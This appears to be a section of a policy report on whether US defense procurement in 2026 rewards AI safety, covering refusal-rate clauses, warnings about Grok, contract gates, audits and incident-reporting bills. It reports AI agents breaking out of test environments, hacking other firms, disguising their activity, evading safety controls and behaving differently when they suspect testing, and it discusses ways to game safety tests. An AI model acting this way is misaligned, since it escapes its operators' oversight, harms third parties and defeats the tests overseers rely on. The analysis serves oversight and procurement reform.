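NSPM-11 requires four properties, including steerability and controllability. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets them as a contract standard under which a system must be secure, tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and severable, meaning the government can cut it off. The standard would exclude systems that fail it if contracts included it with a pass mark, but no public contract does.

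In the same memorandum, Trump told agencies to prioritize research into technologies that make AI steerable and controllable. The research is worthwhile, but the order implies that agencies can't yet buy these properties. If nobody can measure steerability well, a strict requirement might exclude every model and a loose one would exclude none.

The White House memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but none of its public instructions use the term. The definition covers degraded performance, lost data, malfunctions and attacks. It doesn't clearly cover an agent that works well but does something its operators never authorized.

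### Scores and refusals

The Pentagon has not published scores for any frontier model, so outsiders can only look at what officials ask for and praise. When Michael compared models in September, he mentioned their popularity with users and their speed, but not how often they made things up or exceeded their instructions.

Refusal is one kind of behavior that does appear in a contract document. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, which published the story, got the document through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit.

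OpenAI says the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate paper signed by both sides on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version with the same number. The final contract's contents are therefore uncertain, but even by OpenAI's account the Pentagon proposed the clause.

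The Pentagon had a good reason to ask for a limit on refusals, since OpenAI's public models refuse most sensitive military questions, and a model that refuses lawful work isn't acting as its operators intend. But a refusal rate doesn't distinguish a model that recognizes legitimate military work from one that obeys anyone. A buyer who cared about both problems would limit both refusals of lawful requests and compliance with requests that no authorized user should make. The document limits only refusals.

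The D.C. Circuit's worry about Claude's refusals was also about behavioral safety, but the government has not published any comparison of Claude's refusals with those of the models that replaced it.

### Speed against control

Hegseth's January strategy puts speed ahead of alignment, while Trump's June memorandum requires systems that people can steer and control. The memorandum is later and comes from a higher authority, so it should prevail where the two conflict, and it orders the Pentagon to bring its policies into line. But Trump also wants the most advanced models available "without delay", so an official who prefers speed can cite either document.

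Hegseth's strategy has changed decisions, most clearly through the "any lawful use" terms, which Anthropic refused. But no public decision to reject, delay or restrict a model cites Trump's requirement that systems be steerable and controllable.

Under Trump's memorandum, agencies must drop companies that repeatedly act against its policies. It is unclear whether this covers a company whose models keep exceeding their instructions, because the rule is about companies' conduct and the memorandum makes agencies responsible for assurance. No agency is publicly known to have dropped a company for that reason.

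### The warnings about Grok

Safety apparently counted against Grok at first. Most of what is known comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), who said CDAO declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace and too little red-teaming by xAI. If this account is right, it is the clearest known case of the Pentagon turning down a frontier model partly over safety.

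In November 2024, the NSA completed a classified review of several language models. It found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon still included xAI in its July 2025 awards. In a March 15 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cited an NBC News story in which a former defense employee said that xAI was added to the group late. That would have left less time for testing, though the story doesn't show that anyone skipped a test.

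The warnings continued after the award. A GSA team circulated a report that found a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance", meaning Grok too readily did harmful things when asked. Futurism's *Dark Horse*, summarizing the Journal's reporting, adds that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic (eager to please) and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached agency head Ed Forst. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on.

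Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, led a team that circulated memos about Grok's safety. He stepped down in mid-February, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. His public statement praised his team and did not give that reason. Later that month, the Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified settings.

GSA and the Pentagon had similar warnings about Grok but made different decisions. GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on the agency's USAi platform, but Grok stayed off it, largely because of safety concerns. The Pentagon admitted Grok to far more sensitive work because it was trying to end its dependence on Claude, and that need outweighed the warnings.

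The two agencies may also have wanted different things from a model. GSA counted Grok's readiness to comply as a flaw, but the Pentagon might have seen it as a strength, since it was negotiating that same month for an OpenAI model that would rarely refuse.

There are several ways to defend the approval. The NSA's review was 15 months old by February, and xAI had released newer versions of Grok, but the GSA report and the more recent testing can't be dismissed as outdated. The review's concerns were about security and may have had little to do with the model's behavior. Officials may have required fixes that they haven't announced. They also thought Grok was good at imitating an enemy in war games, where some of its faults might do no harm, but no public rule limits it to that use.

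Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested Grok and whether it had made xAI address the concerns of the NSA, GSA and Johnson's team. In her July letter about all eight vendors, she wrote that the Pentagon had not yet given Congress or the public meaningful details about testing and safeguards. In February, a Pentagon spokesman had told the Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

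The federal government arranged more testing only after the Pentagon had approved Grok. In May, xAI agreed to let CAISI, the civilian testing center, evaluate its models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These evaluations could help with future versions, though CAISI can't keep a model off a military network.

A post on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, argues that the administration's own guidelines should bar Grok from federal use because its developer has not shown robust safety testing that outsiders can verify. The argument is stronger for civilian agencies than for defense agencies, because national security systems are largely exempt from the civilian rules. Officials could therefore approve Grok for classified work without breaking those rules.

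### The breakouts of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together and disguised what they were doing. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early August Meta became the third developer to disclose such a breach. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

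All of this happened during tests, and people made some of the mistakes. In its own assessment, published in September, Anthropic said its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It still judged their behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. This matters to a military buyer because an agent on a defense network will also sometimes get wrong information about where it is and what it is allowed to access.

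The table shows what is publicly known about how defense buyers responded.

| Developer | Position with defense buyers at the time | Known change because of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement for classified networks; ChatGPT about to join GenAI.mil | None; ChatGPT joined on August 31 and NATO gained access to a cybersecurity model in November |
| Anthropic | Excluded by the Pentagon, but the NSA was using Mythos | None |
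| Meta | Not among the Pentagon's eight companies | None |
| Google | On GenAI.mil, with an agreement for classified networks | None |

No public record shows that a defense buyer paused a model, questioned a vendor or changed a contract because of the breakouts. The known questions came from Congress, where 29 House members wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They asked OpenAI whether the agents had evaded its safety controls, and cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had sometimes been disconnected during earlier tests.

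The White House met with AI companies in early August, but mainly to discuss a testing framework that Trump had ordered in June, before the disclosures. The companies may have worried about losing business, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that they were pitching ideas to keep federal contracts coming.

The most likely undisclosed delay is to ChatGPT's launch on GenAI.mil, which OpenAI had expected in early July. The breakout may have lengthened the wait, but no official has said so. Grok launched the same day, even though xAI had not disclosed a similar incident, which suggests that the breakout didn't delay ChatGPT in particular. Vincent's report on the launch mentions no new conditions for either company.

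The Pentagon could reasonably treat an office chatbot differently from the agents that escaped. ChatGPT Mil launched mainly as a chatbot, and a chatbot can't break into other systems if it has no way to act on them. This justification weakens as the Pentagon adds features and its staff build more agents.

It is also harder to apply to NATO. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026), published by Defense One in November, reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help. NATO got access to OpenAI's cybersecurity AI about four months after OpenAI's agents broke out during cybersecurity tests. It may have decided that a model good at hacking is also good at finding weaknesses in NATO's own networks, which is a fair reason to want one. It may also have asked for extra safeguards, but none are publicly known.

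Michael's remarks suggest that he expects vendors to handle much of the risk. In June he said that AI companies are responsible for protecting their models from exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that on September 10 he dismissed some warnings about AI as a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the harms. He was responding to a former Anthropic engineer's post about AI destroying humanity, so this wasn't necessarily his view of the breakouts. But he also said that the military needs to use software "in an unconstrained way", and he announced no new checks on how models behave.

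Other parts of the government can act quickly when a model worries them. In June, the Commerce Department issued the order that cut foreign nationals off from two of Anthropic's models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department was regulating who could use a powerful model. A military buyer would also need to ask what the model might do when its own authorized users work with it.

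A more recent test gives buyers another reason to ask about manipulation. In November, federal investigators got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026). All four failed, so the result doesn't help an agency choose among them, but it would matter a great deal to one with a minimum standard for resisting manipulation. No defense buyer is known to have responded, but it is too early to draw conclusions from that.

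### Could safety count under another name?

Reliability tests cover some safety problems, because a model that invents sources is both unsafe and unreliable. But NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing "as required", and an agent can complete the required task by doing something forbidden. Suppose an agent has to collect maintenance records and uses a colleague's password to open a locked database. If evaluators score only the records, the agent passes. A reliability test covers this behavior only if someone has written down what the agent must not do.

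Another reply is that a person approves every important decision. Human approval can catch a bad recommendation, but it governs how an agency uses models and doesn't affect which one it buys. It also works better for a single recommendation than for an agent that takes 200 steps before anyone sees the result. In the DefenseScoop interview about the 2025 awards, Heidy Khlaaf warned that small errors in routine administrative work can accumulate and spread into intelligence and decision-making. Those errors may occur in steps that no one thought needed approval.

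The most plausible reply is that agencies test behavior in secret. The NSA's 2024 review was classified and reportedly influenced some buyers. The NSA also reportedly checked whether a model could get out of its environment, which is close to testing for the kind of failure seen in the summer.

The White House's voluntary testing framework, which includes a classified benchmark for hacking skill, is weaker support for this reply. A test can measure how well a model hacks without showing whether it stays within the limits it was given. The framework may test for both, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details.

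### What the silence shows

A lack of public evidence suggests that an event didn't happen only if the event would probably have left some. GenAI.mil has so many users that the public would probably hear if a major model disappeared from it. But a private question to OpenAI or a new clause in a classified contract could easily stay secret.

Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the Pentagon paused a model on GenAI.mil after the breakouts, and a 90% chance that the public would have heard about a pause. After months of silence, the outsider should lower the first estimate to about 9%. Suppose the outsider also starts at 50% for private questions to vendors, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the public would have heard about them. The same silence should lower that estimate only to about 47%. The starting figures are invented, but they show why silence is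 good evidence against a visible pause and almost no evidence against private questions.

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has rejected, delayed or restricted a frontier model since January 2026 because the model was dishonest, easy to manipulate or likely to exceed its authority. The Pentagon probably did not suspend any model on GenAI.mil because of the summer breakouts. It approved Grok for classified use despite reported warnings, which is evidence that safety concerns did not decide that case. Those concerns may still have led to conditions that aren't public. There is too little public information to tell whether safety influences the choice of models for classified networks in general.

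## How could safety properties be made to count?

The Pentagon could make a model's behavior count in procurement without waiting for Congress. Its officials negotiate other transaction agreements clause by clause, so they could write a minimum standard for behavior into the next one. A buyer has seven main ways to make behavior count, and vendors or officials can game all of them.

| Instrument | Who would run it | What it would measure | How someone could game it |
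|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | CDAO sets the limit and government testers apply it | Whether a failure rate is below the limit | Submit many versions until one passes by luck |
| Weighted score | The team that chooses the vendor | How much safer one model is than another | Score paperwork instead of behavior |
| Acceptance test | Government testers, using the installed copy | Whether the delivered model meets the contract | Train the model on the test |
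| Retest after each update | The office that owns the system | Whether the new version behaves worse | Let the model decline in small steps |
| Incident reports | The vendor reports and the Pentagon investigates | Failures in testing and in use | Look less hard for failures |
| Outside audit | An independent firm | Whether the vendor's claims and controls hold up | Hire a lenient auditor for a narrow job |
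| Approval by type of use | A senior official responsible for the mission | Whether the evidence matches the harm an error could do | Describe a risky use as routine |

### Gates and weighted scores

Suppose officials score two models out of 100 for capability, speed and safety, then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

| Model | Capability | Speed | Safety | Total with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
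|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 82 | 73 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 82 and wins by two points. With the second set, B wins by seven. A leads by 10 points on capability and trails by 40 on safety, so it wins whenever capability has more than four times the weight of safety. An official who sees the scores before setting the weights can therefore choose the winner.

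A safety gate at 60 excludes A, whatever weights the buyer uses. Gates suit failures that no amount of capability can make up for, such as an agent breaking into systems it has no permission to use. But if safety counts only as a gate, a vendor has no reason to make its model safer once it reaches 60. A buyer can avoid this by applying the gate first and then giving safety some weight when comparing the models that pass.

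The weights also matter less than how officials arrive at the safety scores. If they give points for handing in a model card and a usage policy, A and B might both get 90 for safety. A then wins whatever the weights, as long as capability counts for something. The OMB's memo on unbiased AI calls mainly for documents from vendors, so an agency that based its safety score on them could make this mistake. A single score can also hide a serious weakness. A model that almost never invents sources but follows instructions hidden in an enemy's document might still average 80, so honesty and resistance to manipulation need separate gates.

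A bad model can also pass a gate by luck. If the limit is one violation per 100 tasks and testers require 300 consecutive tasks without a violation, an agent with a true violation rate of 1.2% would pass about 2.7% of the time. If its vendor can submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 24%. Testers can prevent this by limiting resubmissions or by requiring a longer clean run after each failure.

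### Acceptance tests and retests

If the contract includes an acceptance test, the agency pays in full only after the delivered model passes. The contract states the kinds of task in the test, the pass mark, and whether a failure leads to repairs, a lower price or termination. It should not include the tasks themselves.

To test an agent, evaluators need tasks in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed. They might leave a working administrator's password in a shared folder and count how often the agent uses it. They should run the test on the installed copy with its real system prompt and connections.

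The Pentagon's testers already have a suitable format, the assurance case, which sets out the test evidence that a system is trustworthy enough to field in particular conditions. But one armed service's case has no formal standing with another. In an example from Courtney, the Air Force certifies a maintenance model for aircraft engines and the Navy wants to use it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and need not even read the Air Force's evidence. A shared acceptance test for the underlying model would let each service concentrate on testing what is different about its own use.

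Testers should retest the model after each update and compare it with the version they originally approved. If they instead compare each version with the previous one and tolerate a drop of one point, ten updates can lower the score by ten points without a failed test. A vendor might also call a large change minor, because the Pentagon's security rules leave unclear whether new weights count as a significant change. The contract could settle this by requiring a retest whenever the weights, the system prompt or the agent's permissions change.

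Many of these tests need powerful computers that can hold both a vendor's newest model and secret scenarios. President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, could eventually provide them. According to *Harden It or Ship It?*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, the president's science adviser and OMB had 90 days to write a roadmap for high-security AI computing, including a national security AI test range. The roadmap was due on September 3 but does not appear to be public as of early December, and there is no public sign that the range exists.

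### Reporting failures

The most specific current proposal is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, the Banks–Gillibrand bill of October. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of at least $100 million to disclose worrying behavior by their models, certify their information every 90 days, and report new problems within 72 hours or seven days, depending on the type of problem. According to Vincent, they would also have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their models' weights and training. The defense secretary would have 180 days after passage to write the detailed rules.

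The sponsors emphasize different dangers. Banks told Vincent that he wants to stop insiders and foreign adversaries from stealing American technology, while Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". One set of disclosures can cover both a company's staffing and whether its agents exceed their instructions, even though the two have little to do with each other.

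The threshold could leave out important vendors. OpenAI's 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed less than $2 million at first. If the rules count money committed instead of the ceiling, a vendor's model could be in wide use for some time before the vendor had to report anything. A developer that sells through an integrator might also fall outside the rules, depending on how officials write them.

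The seven-day deadline for reporting worrying behavior is also weak because, as Vincent describes it, the time starts when the company discovers that a problem is material. A company could delay reporting by taking a long time to decide. Gillibrand had proposed a stricter version in June, in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). In that bill, the seven days also start once a company finds behavior that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The bill has no minimum contract size, and it lists deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action among the behaviors to report. If a model tried to copy its own weights out of the company's systems, the developer would have 72 hours to report it.

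The June bill also does more to connect incidents with purchases. It would require the Pentagon to send each report to the contracting officer, CDAO and the NSA's AI security center, and to notify the armed services committees within seven days. A contracting officer who knows that a vendor's agents broke out of a test can ask for a fix before ordering more. Without this requirement, the reports might go only to security staff who have no say in choosing vendors.

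However, the June bill requires companies to report only behavior that they had not "previously disclosed". A developer could write in every model card that its agents may sometimes evade safeguards, and then argue that it had already disclosed any later evasion. The Pentagon could close this loophole in its guidance by accepting a prior disclosure only if it gave the circumstances of the behavior and its measured rate.

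Neither bill appears to have received a vote or become law by early December, though parts of them may advance in other legislation. According to a video summary from Fox, Banks worked on contractor reporting of insider threats in the annual defense authorization act. A House amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June would require only voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insider threats, which would not give buyers new facts about a model. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a broader proposal that would also add safeguards for federal AI agents.

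### Outside auditors

Auditors can check things that a buyer's tests can't, such as whether a company reran its safety tests after changing a model or ignored a warning from its own staff. On September 29, 2026, companies and Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

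The auditors will therefore start about a month before there is a standard to audit against. Internal controls also differ from model behavior. A company can follow all its procedures and still release an agent that exceeds its authority if those procedures are too weak.

The six companies that signed the accord only partly overlap with the Pentagon's vendors. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are in both groups. Reflection is a vendor but did not sign, while Anthropic signed but remains excluded from Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon could use the audits in selection by making a satisfactory audit a condition of every vendor's contract, whether or not the vendor signed the accord.

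The biggest risk with audits is that the company pays the auditor and can hire another one next year. In cloud security, a partial remedy is that outside firms need accreditation to test services for the government. The Pentagon could go further by choosing the auditor, setting the scope and receiving the full report directly. Even then, auditors could verify a claim such as "our agents rarely exceed their permissions" only if the company had properly measured how often they do.

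Some advocates want companies to disclose more for outsiders to examine. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would cover the use of AI to develop new models. This could matter to a military buyer because a model's flaws might carry over to a successor it helps build.

### Approval by type of use

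A model may be good enough to draft travel orders but not to recommend targets, and an agency can approve it for only the first job. The vendor then loses some business when its model fails a test, but the military can still use the model for the work it does well enough.

Gillibrand's June bill would legally require this for "high-consequence" uses, which include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own networks, autonomous weapons and the analysis of individual Americans. An under secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs or someone more senior would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had completed eight steps, including realistic testing, a list of known failure modes, fallback procedures, usable logs and continued monitoring after deployment. Congress would get 15 days' notice before the first deployment in each category or,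 in extraordinary circumstances, notice within 48 hours afterward.

The hard part is deciding when a use counts. An analyst might ask an office chatbot to summarize reports about a building, and a targeting team might read the summary a week later. The analyst did nothing unusual, but the model's summary supported a strike. Software can help by marking each summary with the model's name and approved uses, so the targeting team knows it must check the original reports before relying on the summary.

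Congress has already ordered risk-based assessments in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 authorization act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the section sets no performance thresholds and leaves "use case-based risk" undefined. They also worry about the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 users a year. A powerful tool for a small targeting team could fall below that number, and it is unclear how the Pentagon would assess it. Officials could also avoid the assessment by limiting the number of accounts.

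According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the Senate version of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill would put the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central repository of incidents. It would also require the Pentagon to write security standards for AI agents. The repository could be especially useful for selecting models if it recorded the exact model and version involved in each incident, because buyers could then look up how each candidate had failed elsewhere.

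According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version has less detail on autonomous weapons and gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* also includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly. How useful the two are together depends on whether officials must read the incident reports before approving a rapid deployment.

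No final version of the act appears to be public as of early December, so any of these provisions could change or disappear. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that the House had passed its version by 216 to 212. The Senate's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), left committee on June 15. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's.

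Testing also needs money, which comes from a separate appropriations bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate text relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to make sure systems work in realistic conditions, but that the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. A legal duty to test would have little effect if the office lacked the staff to do it. Congress had not settled the appropriations by November 23, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

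### Would the delay cost lives?

Hegseth's argument that slow adoption is dangerous applies to every safety measure that takes time. If a better model would help a commander avoid hitting the wrong building, each week of testing delays that help. Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how long a test takes, how often updates go wrong and how soon anyone would notice.

Suppose an office gives a model 1,000 tasks a day. The current version makes a serious error in 2% of them, and a good update would lower that to 1%. Testing a good update for 15 days before installing it would therefore allow 150 avoidable errors. A bad update would raise the rate to 6%, and the office would take 90 days to notice, so installing it untested would cause 3,600 extra errors. With these invented figures, and a test that reliably catches bad updates, testing prevents more errors than it causes if more than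 4% of updates are bad. If users would notice the problem within a day, a long test wouldn't be worthwhile.

Authorizing software causes more delay than testing it. Courtney reports that the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software on their networks, while the paper's proposed review for an intelligence aid would take 15 days. Evaluators could do most of that review while security staff worked on the authorization. Courtney also criticizes the Barrier Removal Board for dealing with obstacles one at a time after they arise, and suggests a standing process for extending one service's approval to the others. Such a process could save more time than skipping the behavioral tests.

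In an emergency, a senior official could still waive a test, preferably in writing and for a fixed period. Staff can also keep using the old model while evaluators test the new one, so a delay is much less disruptive than going without AI.

### Can outsiders test secret uses?

An outside laboratory can't run a real war plan through a model, but it can test most of the relevant behavior without secret material. Testers can give an agent ordinary maintenance files and see whether it uses a stolen password, hides a mistake or obeys instructions planted in a document.

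A sensible division is for outside testers to examine a model's general behavior and for evaluators with clearances to repeat a smaller set of tests with classified data. The classified tests are still necessary because a model may behave differently with unfamiliar data and tools. If the cleared evaluators reject a model that outside testers passed, the outside tests need to change. Congress could receive the full results, and the public could learn what kinds of tests the Pentagon runs and whether it has ever rejected a model.

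### Can a model recognize a test?

Safety gates are more reliable for excluding bad models than for certifying good ones, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. This makes a pass less convincing, but if an agent breaks rules even when it has reason to think people are watching, the buyer can reject it without knowing how it behaves when unobserved.

Models that suspect they are being tested can also behave worse, as when Anthropic's models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation. Testers should therefore run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and treat a large difference in behavior as a failure in itself. They can make the tasks without such signs more realistic by reusing old tasks from an office's records, with the typing errors and missing files left in.

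Buyers can also keep measuring safety after deployment. If an agent exceeded its permissions in one of 1,000 test tasks but in 12 of the first 1,000 real ones, officials should stop trusting the test and restrict the agent. Measuring this requires complete logs, and someone other than the agent has to review them. The reviews won't catch a rare and well-hidden failure in time, so the agent's permissions should also limit how much harm it can do.

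### Would strict terms drive vendors away?

Safety requirements might drive some vendors away. The Pentagon lost Anthropic, whose model its own officials admired, by insisting on "any lawful use". Officials evidently thought that term was worth losing a vendor over, so they can't consistently reject a safety requirement just because a vendor might leave. They would need to argue that safe behavior is worth less than freedom of use.

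Tests and audits burden small companies most, because a $2 million audit takes a far larger share of a start-up's revenue than of Google's. The $100 million threshold in the Banks–Gillibrand bill would exempt some of them. But making safety tests cheap for small companies is better than exempting them, because a small company's agent can do as much damage as a large one's. The Pentagon could pay for the tests itself and give every vendor the same ones.

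Unclear demands can also discourage vendors. Ward & Berry expect that, until the government issues detailed guidance, program offices will differ in their contract terms, their documentation demands and how they balance speed against testing. A company might prefer one strict test that every office accepts to a dozen vague ones.

### Rewarding safety or bidding it down

Requiring models to pass a safety test puts little pressure on a sole supplier. If the Pentagon had found in January 2026 that Claude failed such a test, it would have had no other frontier model on its classified networks. Now it could suspend one vendor's agents and send the work to another, provided the second model is approved and has passed the same test.

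Competition among suppliers can also discourage safety. Hegseth's January strategy ties future funding mainly to usage and mission impact, and models that answer quickly and rarely refuse tend to get used more. Suppose two vendors evenly split $100 million a year in orders, and one spends $5 million on making its agents ask permission before risky steps, which slows them down. If a tenth of its users then switch to the rival, it also loses $5 million in orders, leaving it $10 million worse off.

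Now suppose the Pentagon reserves $30 million of the work for agents that pass a safety gate, and only the careful vendor's do. That vendor gets all $30 million, plus $31.5 million of the remaining $70 million, which is half less a tenth. After subtracting the $5 million it spent, it has $56.5 million instead of the original $50 million. This advantage disappears once the rival passes too, but the Pentagon then has two safer models to choose from.

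Congress has already used purchasing rules this way for security. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors and put its practices into their contracts. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such requirements give vendors a market incentive to build security in from the start. The same reasoning applies to behavior, although officials can check that a server room is locked more easily than they can check that an agent is honest. Basumallik and colleagues note that section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security requirements against how much they would slow AI down, so the incentive could be weak if officials put speed first.

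Whether competition helps also depends on how the Pentagon negotiates. If it bargains with each company in private, every vendor has reason to fear that a rival will offer fewer refusals or lighter safeguards, and so may offer them first itself. A common gate, announced six months ahead, removes that fear because no vendor can win work without passing it. The gate should also apply to models inside integrators' products. Otherwise, a developer whose model failed could still reach users through a system such as Maven.

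If the gate is set so high that only one vendor can pass, the Pentagon will again depend on a single company and will be tempted to waive the rule. The Pentagon could start the gate at a level that at least two vendors can meet, then raise it on a published schedule.
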